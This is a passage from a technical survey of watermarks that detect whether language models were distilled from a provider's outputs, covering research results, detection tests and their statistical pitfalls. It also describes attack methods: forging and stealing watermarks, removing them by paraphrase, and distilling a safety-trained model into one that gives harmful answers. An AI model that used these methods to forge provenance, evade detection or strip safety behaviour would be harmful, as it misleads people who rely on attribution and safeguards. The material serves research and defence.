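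Longer contexts also weaken the mark, because each one appears less often in the student's training data. On translation, the p-value was below 10⁻⁷ with one neighbouring word and below 10⁻⁶ with two, but only below 10⁻³ with three. Quality barely changed, with BLEU scores of 30.8 to 30.9 with the mark and 31.1 without it. Ordinary text in the training data tends to overwrite the altered preferences because they are subtle, so CATER needed more than half of the data to be marked, whereas the lexical watermark had needed 10%.

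### Waves in the probabilities

*Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) adapted the cosine mark for image classifiers to models that label text. Its method, DRW, marks the model's probabilities instead of its finished sentences. To turn words into positions along a wave, DRW gives every token in the vocabulary a random list of numbers, combines the list with a secret vector and rescales the result to a value g between 0 and 1. This value replaces the number that the image mark computed from the pixels.

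Unlike the image version, DRW can also mark labels returned without probabilities, because the server draws the label at random from the altered probabilities. If the wave raises "negative" to 64% for one input and lowers it to 36% for another, the labels will follow these proportions on average. The random draw lowers accuracy because it sometimes returns a class to which the teacher assigned a low probability. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 88.4%, even though the server marked only half of the inputs. On the other three tasks, it fell by 1.2 points or less.

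Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, extended the idea to whole sentences with a method called GINSEW. The provider splits the vocabulary at random into two halves and computes g from the second token of the customer's input. At each step of the answer, the server adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the first half to get Q. It then uses g in the image mark's cosine formula to raise or lower Q, and gives the second half the remaining probability. Within each half, the server scales all token probabilities by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The parameter ε sets the height of the wave. At 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, a Q of 0.5 becomes 0.64 at the top of the wave and 0.36 at the bottom. Since g depends only on the input, the whole answer leans towards the same half of the vocabulary, and the lean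 differs from one input to another.

To look for the wave in a suspect model, a tester sends it many inputs and records g and the total probability of the first half at each step. The tester then measures the signal's strength at different frequencies with the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, a method from astronomy for unevenly spaced data. As with the image mark, the score compares the strength at the secret frequency with the strength at other frequencies, and someone who tries the wrong key sees no peak.

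For each task, Zhao and colleagues trained 20 students on marked answers and 30 models on the original data, then ranked all 50 by score. They also tested detection when the distiller replaces words in the student's answers with random synonyms. "Detection" in the table is mean average precision, which is 100% if every copied model ranks above every independent one. A random order would average about 44%.

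| Mark | Translation quality (BLEU) | Detection | Detection after random synonyms | Story quality (ROUGE-L) | Detection | Detection after random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | – | – | 16.5 | – | – |
| Lexical | 33.9 | 100% | 63.1% | 15.8 | 100% | 59.6% |
| CATER | 33.8 | 76.4% | 68.5% | 15.6 | 83.2% | 64.2% |
| GINSEW | 34.2 | 100% | 87.7% | 16.1 | 100% | 93.2% |

GINSEW performed better in both quality and detection, but the result depends on the student model. A student with a third as many layers lost only one BLEU point, but detection fell to 64%, so a distiller could avoid detection by accepting a slightly worse model. The method also needed about half of the training data to be marked. In almost all of the experiments, the tester had open-model access. In the one reported test on text alone, the score was 8.35, compared with about 18 from probabilities.

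### Scores without a calibrated p-value

A GINSEW score of 8.35 has no fixed meaning as evidence. The researchers chose a threshold of 5 because no unmarked model in their experiments exceeded it, and concluded that the false positive rate was zero. But if 30 innocent models produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. DRW has the same problem because it was tested on only 20 innocent models per task, although those models scored at most 4.8 and the copied models scored at least 16.2. Sander and colleagues objected that GINSEW lacks a grounded statistical test and that its detection procedure assumes the tester has inputs from the suspect model's training data.

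The synonym marks give a p-value, but it relies on the assumption that an innocent model matches the secret rule 50% of the time. If the true rate is higher, collecting more text makes a false accusation more likely. For example, if the rule slightly favours common words, an innocent model might match it 55% of the time. In a sample of 100 words, that difference is one standard deviation, which is too small to notice. In a sample of 2,500 words, it is five standard deviations, and the p-value falls below one in a million.

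Sander and colleagues observed this when they ran the published code for the synonym test on unmarked instructions and answers:

| Lines of unmarked text | P-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ |

CATER estimates the innocent match rate from the provider's training data, which is better than assuming that synonyms are used equally often. But the suspect may write about other subjects, where the rate may differ. If an innocent model writes "area" 90% of the time, and 80% of its uses follow an article, it matches the rule in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. With 100 occurrences, that is more than four standard deviations above the 52% expected in the example above.

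CATER warned that a provider could use the method to sue innocent competitors, and advised judges to require a p-value below 10⁻⁶. But the unmarked text in the table fell below that threshold at 500 lines, so it would still have been flagged. Tests from 2024 onwards avoid the assumption by using a keyed hash, which fixes the chance of a match regardless of which words an innocent model prefers.

### Embedding services

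Some companies sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Customers use them for tasks such as search and classification, and a distiller can train a student to produce the same numbers. *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023) introduced the first watermark for these services, EmbMarker. The provider secretly chooses a set of moderately common trigger words and a target embedding w. If a text contains n trigger words, the service returns

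(1 − Q)e + Qw, with Q = min(n, m)/m

scaled to length 1, where e is the true embedding and m is a fixed maximum. With m = 3, one trigger word moves the embedding a third of the way to the target, and three replace it altogether. Very common triggers would spoil too many embeddings, while rare ones would leave the student too few examples to learn from. The provider tests a suspect service by checking whether texts with trigger words land closer to w than texts without them.

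Every marked embedding moves towards the same target point, so a distiller can locate that point and subtract it. *WARDEN* (2024) demonstrated this attack and responded by using several targets. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, then exploited the trigger words. The distiller chooses the input texts, so it can paraphrase each one several times and average the embeddings. Many trigger words drop out, and the mark fades. Shetty's alternative, WET, applies a secret linear transformation to every embedding, whatever words the text contains. To test a suspect, the provider reverses the transformation and compares the result with the original embedding. Detection remained nearly perfect after paraphrasing. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) continued research on marks for these services in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection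 in Embedding-as-a-Service*.

### The return of synonyms in 2026

For text, most research after 2023 moved to marks in the sampling step, such as the green list. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection*, went back to synonyms. Their system, SAFESEAL, edits an answer after the model has finished it, in four steps:

1. It sets aside names, times and other specific facts, and considers only the remaining nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
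2. A small language model suggests replacements that fit about 200 tokens of context.
3. It discards a replacement if the new sentence differs too much in meaning from the old one, and skips the word unless at least two candidates remain.
4. A keyed tournament like that of SynthID-Text picks the winner, with closer synonyms more likely to enter.

The contextual suggestions are meant to avoid repeating errors such as "a outstanding deal" for "a great deal", which a fixed dictionary would produce, but they do not always preserve the meaning. In the researchers' own example, "decided to get action" became "agreed to get initiative", and "breaks and giveaways" became "changes and promotions". Human raters still preferred SAFESEAL's texts to those of six other watermarks, giving them 56 votes against 24 for the runner-up. SAFESEAL's editing added 3.4 seconds to an average response time of 4.7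 seconds, while SynthID-Text added 0.2 seconds.

SAFESEAL detects its mark with a neural network rather than by counting matches. The network receives the text and the key and estimates the probability that they belong together. The researchers trained it on matching and mismatched pairs of texts and keys, so one detector can serve several providers or customers. It recognized 98.2% of marked texts, 71.1% after a standard paraphrasing program had rewritten them, and 19.2% after a more aggressive rewriting attack.

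To test detection after distillation, Dang and colleagues trained student models on marked news summaries. The detector flagged 68.3% of the summaries from a student trained on 10,000 examples and 72.8% from one trained on 20,000. On these short texts, detection rates were 5.4% for a competing synonym mark and nearly zero for marks added in the sampling step. The test for the 2021 lexical watermark found no evidence of the mark in either student (p = 1.0), although in the original experiments it had transferred well to a student trained on 287,000 news articles.

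The 72.8% is a share of texts, and its strength as evidence depends on how often the detector flags texts from an innocent model. The detector wrongly flagged 1.9% of unmarked texts from a DeepSeek model and 7.3% from a Mistral model. Both rates are far below 72.8%, so the signal is probably real. However, a trained detector may respond to the teacher's style as well as to the mark, so the best comparison would be with a student trained on unmarked summaries from the same teacher. As with GINSEW, the method does not fix the false positive rate in advance, so a tester would have to measure it on innocent models.

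## 2023 to 2025: Students can learn a text watermark, and so can forgers

A synonym rule is easy for a student to learn, because "outstanding" always replaces "great". Marks in the sampling step are less obvious, because the tokens they favour change with every watermark window and the changes look random without the key. In 2023, researchers still knew little about whether a model trained on such texts would learn the pattern.

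### Why a student inherits the mark

Training adjusts the student to reduce −log p(x) for each token x the teacher wrote, where p(x) is the probability the student gave that token. Over many examples, the total is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the teacher's answers. The student therefore copies any regular preference in those answers, including those that come from the watermark key.

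In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the key gives "overcast" the number 0.5 and "grey" the number 0.7. Suppose the window is "cold and", and these two words are the only candidates. Under a fixed key, the numbers are the same every time this window occurs, so the server picks "grey" whenever the teacher gives "overcast" a probability below 66%. If the teacher gives "grey" a probability of 40% in 1,000 such sentences, the marked teacher writes "grey" all 1,000 times, compared with about 400 times for an unmarked teacher. A student trained on these sentences learns to write "grey" after "cold and", although it has no key and runs no watermarking rule.

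Gumbel-max is distortion-free only on average over all keys, and the student trains on text generated with just one. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev noted in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that no provider can achieve this average in practice.

### Testing three watermarks

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tested how well student models learn text watermarks, with two uses in mind. The developer of an open model could build a watermark into the model's parameters, so that the mark would appear whatever software the user ran. A forger could train a model to imitate another company's mark.

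They compared two training methods. In logit-based distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities after the watermark has altered them. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), where q is the teacher's altered probability for a token and p is the student's. The sum is zero when the two lists are identical. The training texts can be ordinary human writing, because the watermark is in the probabilities. This method suits a provider that wants to watermark its own open model, because it requires access to the altered probabilities and a shared vocabulary.

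In sampling-based distillation, the teacher generates watermarked texts and the student trains on them in the usual way. This requires only the texts, so an API customer can do it too.

The researchers tested the green list, Gumbel-max and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which has no watermark window. That scheme uses the next set of random numbers in a fixed sequence, here 256 sets long, for each token of an answer. The server can start each answer at a different point in the sequence, so the same prompt doesn't always produce the same text.

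Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, served as both teacher and student. For the sampling-based method, the teacher generated 640,000 texts of 256 tokens each, or 164 million tokens. Training a student on them took about four hours on four GPUs. Each student then generated 5,000 200-token continuations of news articles, and the researchers ran the ordinary watermark detector on them. The table gives the median p-value for a single text, which would be 0.5 for unmarked text.

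| Watermark | Teacher with the key | Logit-based student | Sampling-based student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, no window, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, window of 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, window of 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green list, window of 1, δ = 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-max, window of 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
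| Gumbel-max, window of 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max, window of 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fixed sequence, 1 starting point | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Fixed sequence, 256 starting points | 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 | 10⁻⁴ |

The values for the fixed sequence cannot fall below 10⁻⁴, because the detector compares each text with 10,000 unmarked ones. The result for Gumbel-max with a window of two probably overstates the evidence, because the detector's formula counts repeated tokens each time they appear. In the sampling-based student's texts, 34% of three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% for the original model.

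Students learned the marks that distort the text most. These marks also lowered the quality of the students' writing. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, was 11.8 for the original model, 16.5 for the teacher with a one-token green list, and 19.2 for the student trained on text sampled from that teacher.

Watermarks with little distortion need more data. Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training text from 5 million to 164 million tokens, and the p-values kept falling. For the green list with a window of two, five times as much logit-based training lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012.

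A student can learn the watermark even if it differs from the teacher. Pythia 1.4B, which is smaller than the teacher and has a different vocabulary, learned the one-token green-list watermark well enough for it to be detected with a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The user's sampling settings didn't hide the watermark either. It was stronger at temperature zero, where the student always picks its most probable token.

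Further training on ordinary text made the mark undetectable in 200-token texts. The researchers trained three logit-based students, whose texts had been clearly detectable, on up to 41 million tokens of web text, a quarter of the amount used to teach them the mark. A much larger sample might still show a fainter trace.

### How window length governs learning

Since the green lists of different windows are unrelated, a student has to learn the preferences for each window separately, and the number of possible windows grows very quickly with their length. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each one-token window occurs about 5,000 times on average in 164 million tokens of training text. There are about a billion possible two-token windows, or six for every token of training text, and 33 trillion possible three-token windows. Windows in common phrases still recur often enough for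 the student to learn some of their preferences, which explains why the mark fades gradually as windows get longer.

With no window, the green list is the same at every position, and the students' text carried the watermark about as strongly as the teacher's. Zhao and colleagues had proposed this version because it survives editing well.

A student may have learned some of the watermark even if a single text has a high p-value. For the sampling-based student with a four-token window, the median p-value of 0.3 corresponds to a score about half a standard deviation above the average for unmarked text. If 100 such texts shared no windows, their combined score would be about five standard deviations above average. The radioactivity test of 2024 pools evidence in this way, so a provider can use traces that are far too weak to identify a single text.

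### From student to forger

A provider that wants to catch distillers needs a mark that students learn. But anyone who can buy the provider's answers can train such a student, and its texts then carry the provider's mark even though the provider's model did not write them. This is called spoofing, and it weakens the mark as evidence of who wrote a text. It also complicates accusations of distillation, because a company might innocently collect forged texts from the web and train on them, and a test score alone would not refute a distiller who claimed to have done the same.

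Gu and colleagues demonstrated the risk with a safety-trained chat model that refused every harmful request in their test. They collected 52,000 of its watermarked answers, removed the refusals and trained another model on the rest. The second model gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests, and testing those answers for the first model's watermark gave a median p-value of 0.002. That misses a strict threshold of 0.001, so simple distillation produced only a weak forgery. They still concluded that a watermark should be used only to show that a language model wrote a text, not to blame a particular model.

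Jovanović and colleagues produced much stronger forgeries through what they called watermark stealing, which estimates the watermark's rules from the provider's answers. They used 30,000 queries, which cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, but about 10,000 gave similar results. The attacker could then forge any number of texts without further queries. On average, more than 80% of the forged texts passed as watermarked on a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 and also met a minimum standard of quality, as judged by GPT-4. Harmful texts passed about as often as harmless ones.

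The main target was a version of the green list that researchers had considered safe. Its window covers three tokens, but the green list depends only on the candidate token and whichever of the four tokens (the candidate and the three in the window) has the lowest hash value. That leaves far fewer combinations to learn than if the list depended on all three tokens in the window. When the hash did use all three, success rates fell to between 54% and 77%, compared with 82% to 96% for a one-token window.

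In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) used radioactivity to forge watermarks. They trained students on about 10,000 marked texts, then amplified the watermark the students had inherited. With a green-list watermark, 51% to 97% of the forgeries passed a threshold meant to allow one false positive in 1,000, compared with 19% to 90% of texts from students without the amplification. When teacher and student came from different model families, the success rate was 35% to 42%.

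These figures need some caution because an unmarked model also passed the same threshold in 7% to 9% of cases on creative writing, far from the detector's nominal false positive rate. The results for SynthID-Text varied even more, with about 80% of the forgeries passing on creative writing but only 1% to 8% on book reports.

In *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a distilled student to train new models that either carried a stronger watermark or lost it. They tested two kinds of green list and SynthID-Text, and report that the new models kept their general abilities. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed strategies of earlier watermark-stealing attacks with one that adapts as the forged text develops.

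### Defences and what they cost

Longer windows make the watermark harder to forge, but students also inherit it less strongly and editing damages it more easily. A token keeps its score only if neither it nor any token in its window changes. If someone changes a random 10% of tokens, the probability that a token keeps its score is 0.9² = 81% for a one-token window, 66% for three tokens and 31% for ten.

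A medium window length may suit a provider that mainly wants to detect distillation. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, tried to forge a version of Gumbel-max from a collection of marked texts. They forged most texts when the window was two tokens, but succeeded in at most 3% of cases when it was three. Gu and colleagues' student model still inherited a measurable trace at three tokens. The provider can add up that trace over many texts, while a forger needs a strong mark in each one. This advantage is not permanent, because a forger can learn more by collecting more data.

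**Using several keys** gives the student more rules to learn and fewer examples of each. Gu and colleagues marked half of the training texts with one key and half with another. For the one-token green list, the student's median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to between 0.01 and 0.03 for each key. The detector also has to try every key and correct for the extra chances of a false match, which reduces its power somewhat. Using several keys helped only a little against stealing. When Jovanović and colleagues had the server choose among four keys for each answer, 68% to 73% of forgeries still succeeded.

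Changing keys at every token works worse. If γ is 0.25 and a token counts as green when either of two keys favours it, unmarked text is already 1 − 0.75² = 44% green. Jovanović and colleagues found a smaller share of green tokens in their marked texts.

Using several keys can also help identify forgeries. Milis and colleagues describe a proposal by Aremu and colleagues in which the server picks one key at random for each answer. A genuine answer then matches only one key, while a forgery learned from many answers tends to match several. Texts from Gu and colleagues' student model likewise carried traces of both keys. For a provider investigating distillation, this pattern would suggest that a model had learned from a collection of marked answers rather than passing on answers from the provider's API.

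**Signed marks** hide a cryptographic signature in the text that only the provider can create but anyone can verify with a public key. Milis and colleagues considered these schemes impractical so far because some work only if an unbroken stretch of the original text survives, and others are too difficult to construct for low-entropy text. They would also be of little use against distillation. If a student could learn to produce valid signatures in new texts, so could a forger. A secure signature can therefore identify text written by the provider's model, but not text written by a student.

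Most providers keep their detectors private to deny forgers feedback. Jovanović and colleagues forged watermarked text without a detector, but access to one that answered only yes or no raised their success rate to nearly 100%, because an attacker could generate five texts and keep the best.

### Could detection be public?

In October 2026, Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. Such a detector would also let a school or social media platform check a text without asking each provider for access, and let someone who received an email find out whether an AI agent had written it.

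The researchers compared attackers who had no detector with attackers whose detector gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score for every token. They used a window of three tokens and a false positive rate of one in 1,000. To forge a watermark, the attacker rephrased human-written answers or replaced 10% of their words. Without a detector, or with only a yes-or-no answer, at most about 1% of attempts succeeded. With token scores, success ranged from 1% to 79%, depending on the watermark and the method. The researchers concluded that a provider should not publish a fully transparent detector. The detector mattered less for removing a watermark, because plain rephrasing without a detector already erased the mark in 70% to 95% of texts.

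As a compromise, they propose publishing half of the watermark. The server has two keys and chooses one at random for each token. The provider releases a detector for the first key and keeps the second key private. The public detector is weaker because each key marks only half of the tokens. It recognized 91% of untouched marked texts, compared with 98.3% for the two keys together.

An attacker guided by the public detector raises the score for the public key and leaves the private one almost unchanged. The provider can test for this imbalance:

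1. For each token, it subtracts the private score from the public score, and adds up the differences to get T.
2. It flips the sign of each difference at random, which amounts to swapping the two keys at that position, and calculates T again.
3. It repeats this 50,000 times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original T.

In an untouched text the two keys are interchangeable, so a very large T is rare. The count therefore gives a p-value without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The test wrongly flagged 0.17% of about 6,000 untouched marked texts as forgeries, compared with a nominal rate of 0.1%.

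The split stopped many forgeries, but not all. When attackers with token scores could replace 20% of the words, 99% of their texts passed the public detector and 85% passed the provider's combined test. The test for imbalance flagged 78% of that 85%, which left 19% of all the attackers' texts undetected. More careful attackers stopped once they had moderately exceeded the public threshold, and 45% of their forgeries escaped both tests. Milis and colleagues judged the risk real but limited, and suggested that a public detector in real use should return only a yes or no and limit the number of queries.

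The imbalance test offers little protection against forgers who learn from a collection of marked answers, because they pick up both keys' preferences equally and the two scores rise together. The provider has to rely on the length of the window instead.

A public detector could also help a distiller, who could run a student's answers through it before release and keep adjusting the model until the detector no longer found the mark. The provider could still test for the private key's mark, which the distiller could not check in advance. But further training on ordinary text would probably weaken the traces of both keys together.

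## 2024: The test that finds an inherited watermark

Gu and colleagues found inherited watermarks with an ordinary detector, but their student models were trained only on watermarked output. A distiller may mix the copied answers with much more data from elsewhere, which weakens the inherited watermark. In 2024, Sander and colleagues published a test for this case. With open access to the student model, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, even though the tester had no record of that text.

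### Why the ordinary detector fails

The simplest way to test Bob's model is to collect a large amount of its text and run Alice's watermark detector on it. Sander and colleagues reported at the NeurIPS conference that they struggled to get p-values below 0.1 with this approach when the marked share of the training data was low.

The trace appears only after watermark windows that appeared in the student's marked training text. After any other window, the student produces green tokens at the ordinary rate γ. With Llama's vocabulary and a window of two tokens, 14 million tokens of training text can cover at most 1.4% of the possible windows.

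Suppose γ is 0.25, 5% of the tokens in Bob's text follow windows that his model learned, and 35% of those tokens are green. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, Alice counts about 2,550 green ones instead of the expected 2,500. The standard deviation is 43, so the surplus of 50 could easily be chance. If she could pick out the 500 tokens that follow learned windows, she would count 175 green ones instead of the expected 125. The surplus is the same, but it is now more than five standard deviations.

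Alice could also score far more text, since a small surplus is easier to detect in a larger sample. But repeated phrases distort the ordinary detector's p-values, and the distortion grows with the sample. Over about a million tokens, the detector can give extremely low p-values even for models that were never trained on marked text. A usable test therefore has to treat repeats more strictly.

### The null hypothesis

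The test works on combinations of a watermark window and the token that Bob's model chose after it. Alice scores N of these combinations and counts how many of the chosen tokens are green. If the choices have no connection with her key, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for a count of s is

p = Σ C(N, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = s to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. For Gumbel-max, Alice uses the gamma distribution instead.

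Strictly speaking, the null hypothesis is that the count follows the binomial distribution. Sander and colleagues proved that it does for every model not trained on Alice's marked text, provided that the scored combinations are all different and none already appears in the model's context when it generates the token. If both conditions hold and the p-value is tiny, Alice can reject the claim that Bob's model was not trained on her marked text.

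The proof relies on the randomness of the key, so unlike the synonym tests, it does not need an assumption about innocent word choice.

The paper also defines radioactivity numerically. A dataset is α-radioactive for a test if the test can reject the null hypothesis with a p-value below α. 10⁻⁶-radioactive data therefore leaves a much clearer trace than data that is only 10⁻²-radioactive.

### Reading mode

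If Alice has open-model access, she doesn't need Bob's model to write anything. She has it read text that her own model marked:

1. Alice takes marked text from her record of Bob's queries. If she has no such record, she generates new marked text of the kind he probably collected.
2. She runs the text through Bob's model, which predicts the next token at every position from the tokens before it.
3. At each position, she notes the token that Bob's model considers most probable.
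4. She hashes the preceding tokens of the marked text with her key and checks whether the predicted token is on the resulting green list.
5. She counts the green predictions and calculates the p-value.

Suppose the marked text contains "cold and grey" and the window is two tokens long. After "cold and", Bob's model predicts "windy". Alice checks whether "windy" is green and ignores "grey", the word her own model wrote. She uses the marked text only to give Bob's model the window "cold and" in a context like the one where it may have learned to prefer certain green tokens. Bob's model makes each prediction without seeing the next word, so an innocent model cannot score well simply because the text is marked.

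Reading mode is also fast because a model can process all the tokens of a text in one pass but has to generate new text one token at a time. Sander and colleagues ran a million tokens through the student in about two hours on a single GPU.

### Prompts and a filter for closed models

With closed-model access, Alice sees only the text that Bob's model returns. She sends the model instructions that her own model generated and scores the answers. If she has a record of Bob's queries, she repeats them, because his model is likely to reproduce parts of the watermarked answers it trained on.

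She cannot choose which windows appear in the answers, so she filters out the unhelpful ones. She scores a token only if its window occurs in her record or, if she has no record, in newly generated marked text. With a full record and a marked share of 1%, this filter lowered the p-value from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 scored tokens.

The filter made less difference with unmarked prompts and a student whose marked share was 10%. Averaged over ten runs, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴·⁷ without a filter, 10⁻⁵·² with a filter built from new text and 10⁻⁵·⁵ with one built from the record. The weakest of the ten results, which matters to a provider that can run the test only once, improved more, from 0.013 without a filter to 0.004 with the first filter and 0.0002 with the second.

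The closed-model test is slower and requires access to Bob's API. In the main experiment, the student wrote about 1.5 million tokens, of which 600,000 remained after filtering and de-duplication. This took roughly 10,000 queries and five hours on one GPU. Sander and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 queries can be enough for a confident result.

### Removing repeats and copied phrases

The two conditions in the proof lead to two de-duplication rules. The first is to score each combination of window and token only once, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended for ordinary detection.

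Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, showed that counting repeated tokens causes false positives. For each watermark setting, they ran a million tests, checking 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens against ten keys. The standard z-test's false positive rate was far above its nominal rate. A passage about a genus of insects got a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it kept repeating a few tokens. Replacing the z-test with exact distributions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Once the researchers also stopped counting repeats, the measured false positive rates matched the nominal ones for all watermarks with a window. They also tried a stricter rule that scores each window only once, but it discards more tokens and so detects fewer marked texts.

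A radioactivity test also needs the second rule, because Alice prompts Bob's model with marked text and language models often repeat text from their prompts. If she asks the model to repeat a marked sentence, it will return a marked sentence even if Bob never trained it on her model's outputs. In a closed-model test, Alice therefore skips every window that already occurs in her prompt.

The same thing can happen in reading mode when a text repeats itself. Sander and colleagues give the example of a marked text that contains "The weather is nice" twice, where "nice" is green after "weather is". On the second occurrence, an innocent model is likely to predict "nice" because it has just read that sentence. Alice therefore scores only the prediction after the first "weather is", when the model has not yet seen "nice" follow those words.

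The researchers tested a student that had trained only on unmarked text, for which p-values should average 0.5. They always applied the first rule, and compared the results with and without the second:

| Access | Average p-value with the second rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed model | 0.42 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

Without the second rule, the closed-model test would have flagged an innocent company with apparent certainty. Applying the rule brings the averages close to 0.5, though they are still slightly too low. The researchers suspect this is because some dependence remains between sequences shorter than the ones they de-duplicate.

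To save computing time, the researchers varied the keys and texts but used the same innocent student throughout. For the open-model test, they ran 24 trials with eight watermark settings. This check can expose gross errors like the one in the table, but 24 trials cannot confirm a false positive rate of one in 100,000. For rates that low, the test depends on the mathematical argument. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, the thesis that includes this study, acknowledges that the check alone does not establish the test's validity.

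Sander and colleagues applied both rules again in 2026 for their TextSeal watermark, skipping copied windows within each text, then pooling the combinations from all texts and removing the repeats. Meta lists the radioactivity test in Meta Seal, its collection of watermarking tools.

### The experiment with Llama models

The teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B, an open chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Sander and colleagues gave it an instruction and three examples and asked it to write 20 more instruction-answer pairs. They repeated this until they had 100,000 usable pairs, about 14 million tokens. That is comparable in size to well-known collections of the time, such as the 6 million tokens used to train Stanford's Alpaca.

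They produced one set with a green-list watermark and one without. The green list contained a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25), the bonus δ was 3, and the window was two tokens. At this strength, the ordinary detector could find the watermark in about 100 tokens of the teacher's text with a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

They mixed the two sets into six training collections of equal size, in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the pairs were watermarked. They trained a separate student on each collection, with three passes through the data. The students started from Llama-1-7B, an older model that Meta had trained on different data, so that any similarity to the teacher would not come from a shared starting point.

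The two Llama generations use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a paper on tracing documents in training data, lists the need for a shared tokenizer as a limitation of the test. In reading mode, Alice can look up a predicted token on her green list only if the token is in her vocabulary. With closed-model access, she can instead split Bob's text with her own tokenizer. A mark can survive a difference in vocabulary between teacher and student, as it did in Gu and colleagues' Pythia student.

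The mark had little visible effect on the students' abilities. The table gives their scores in per cent on five standard benchmarks:

| Model | Natural Questions (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) | MMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 28.4 |
| 0% marked | 5.0 | 33.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 33.6 |
| 5% marked | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
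| 50% marked | 4.1 | 35.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 35.0 |
| 100% marked | 5.6 | 36.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 31.0 |

The scores rise and fall without a clear pattern. The largest drop in programming, from 12.8% to 9.8%, is a difference of five problems out of the benchmark's 164. But the students also learned few new skills from the teacher, since only their MMLU score clearly improved. They mainly learned to answer instructions properly. When asked for three ways to protect the environment, the untrained model gave three and then invented a grading rubric, while the trained students stopped after a short list. The experiment is therefore better evidence about copying a chat model's style of answering than about copying difficult reasoning.

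### How small a share the test could detect

For the open-model test, Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions. The p-values below are approximate, and "full record" means Alice knows exactly which marked pairs Bob used.

| Access | Full record | No record |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | below 10⁻³⁰ at a marked share of 1% | below 10⁻⁵ at 5%, below 10⁻¹⁰ at 10% |
| Closed model | below 10⁻¹⁰ at 1% | about 10⁻⁵ at 10% |

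A 5% share is 5,000 pairs, or about 700,000 marked tokens. The trace they leave can be very faint and still be detectable. Over 225,000 predictions, a green share of 25.4% instead of the 25% expected by chance gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

The closed-model test without a record is the weakest of the four. With a marked share of 10% and 250,000 tokens, its average p-value was about 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻¹² in reading mode.

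Between a full record and none, the result depends on the degree of supervision, the share of the recorded outputs that Bob actually used. The researchers varied it for the student with a marked share of 5%, using reading mode:

| Degree of supervision | Average log₁₀ p |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.8 |
| 1% | −6.5 |
| 5% | −16.0 |
| 10% | below −30 |

A log₁₀ p of −5.8 means a p-value of about 1.6 in a million. If Bob trained on 5,000 marked pairs, a degree of 0.1% means that Alice's record contains five million pairs. Almost all the text she feeds his model is then new to it, so the test does about as well as it would without a record. The record becomes valuable once Bob has trained on several per cent of it, because his model has partly memorized those texts and tends to predict the same green tokens.

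Nearly all of these figures are averages of log₁₀ p over ten batches of text, and an average can hide weak results. For example, p-values of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁸ average to 10⁻⁵ on this scale. The researchers trained only one student for each marked share, so the spread between batches does not show how much the result would change if Bob retrained his model. They also warn that 5% is not a universal threshold, because the necessary share depends on the watermark and the training method.

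A low p-value is evidence that marked text entered the training data, but Bob may not have put it there knowingly. Sander and colleagues point out that crowd workers paid to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT.

### What strengthens or weakens the trace

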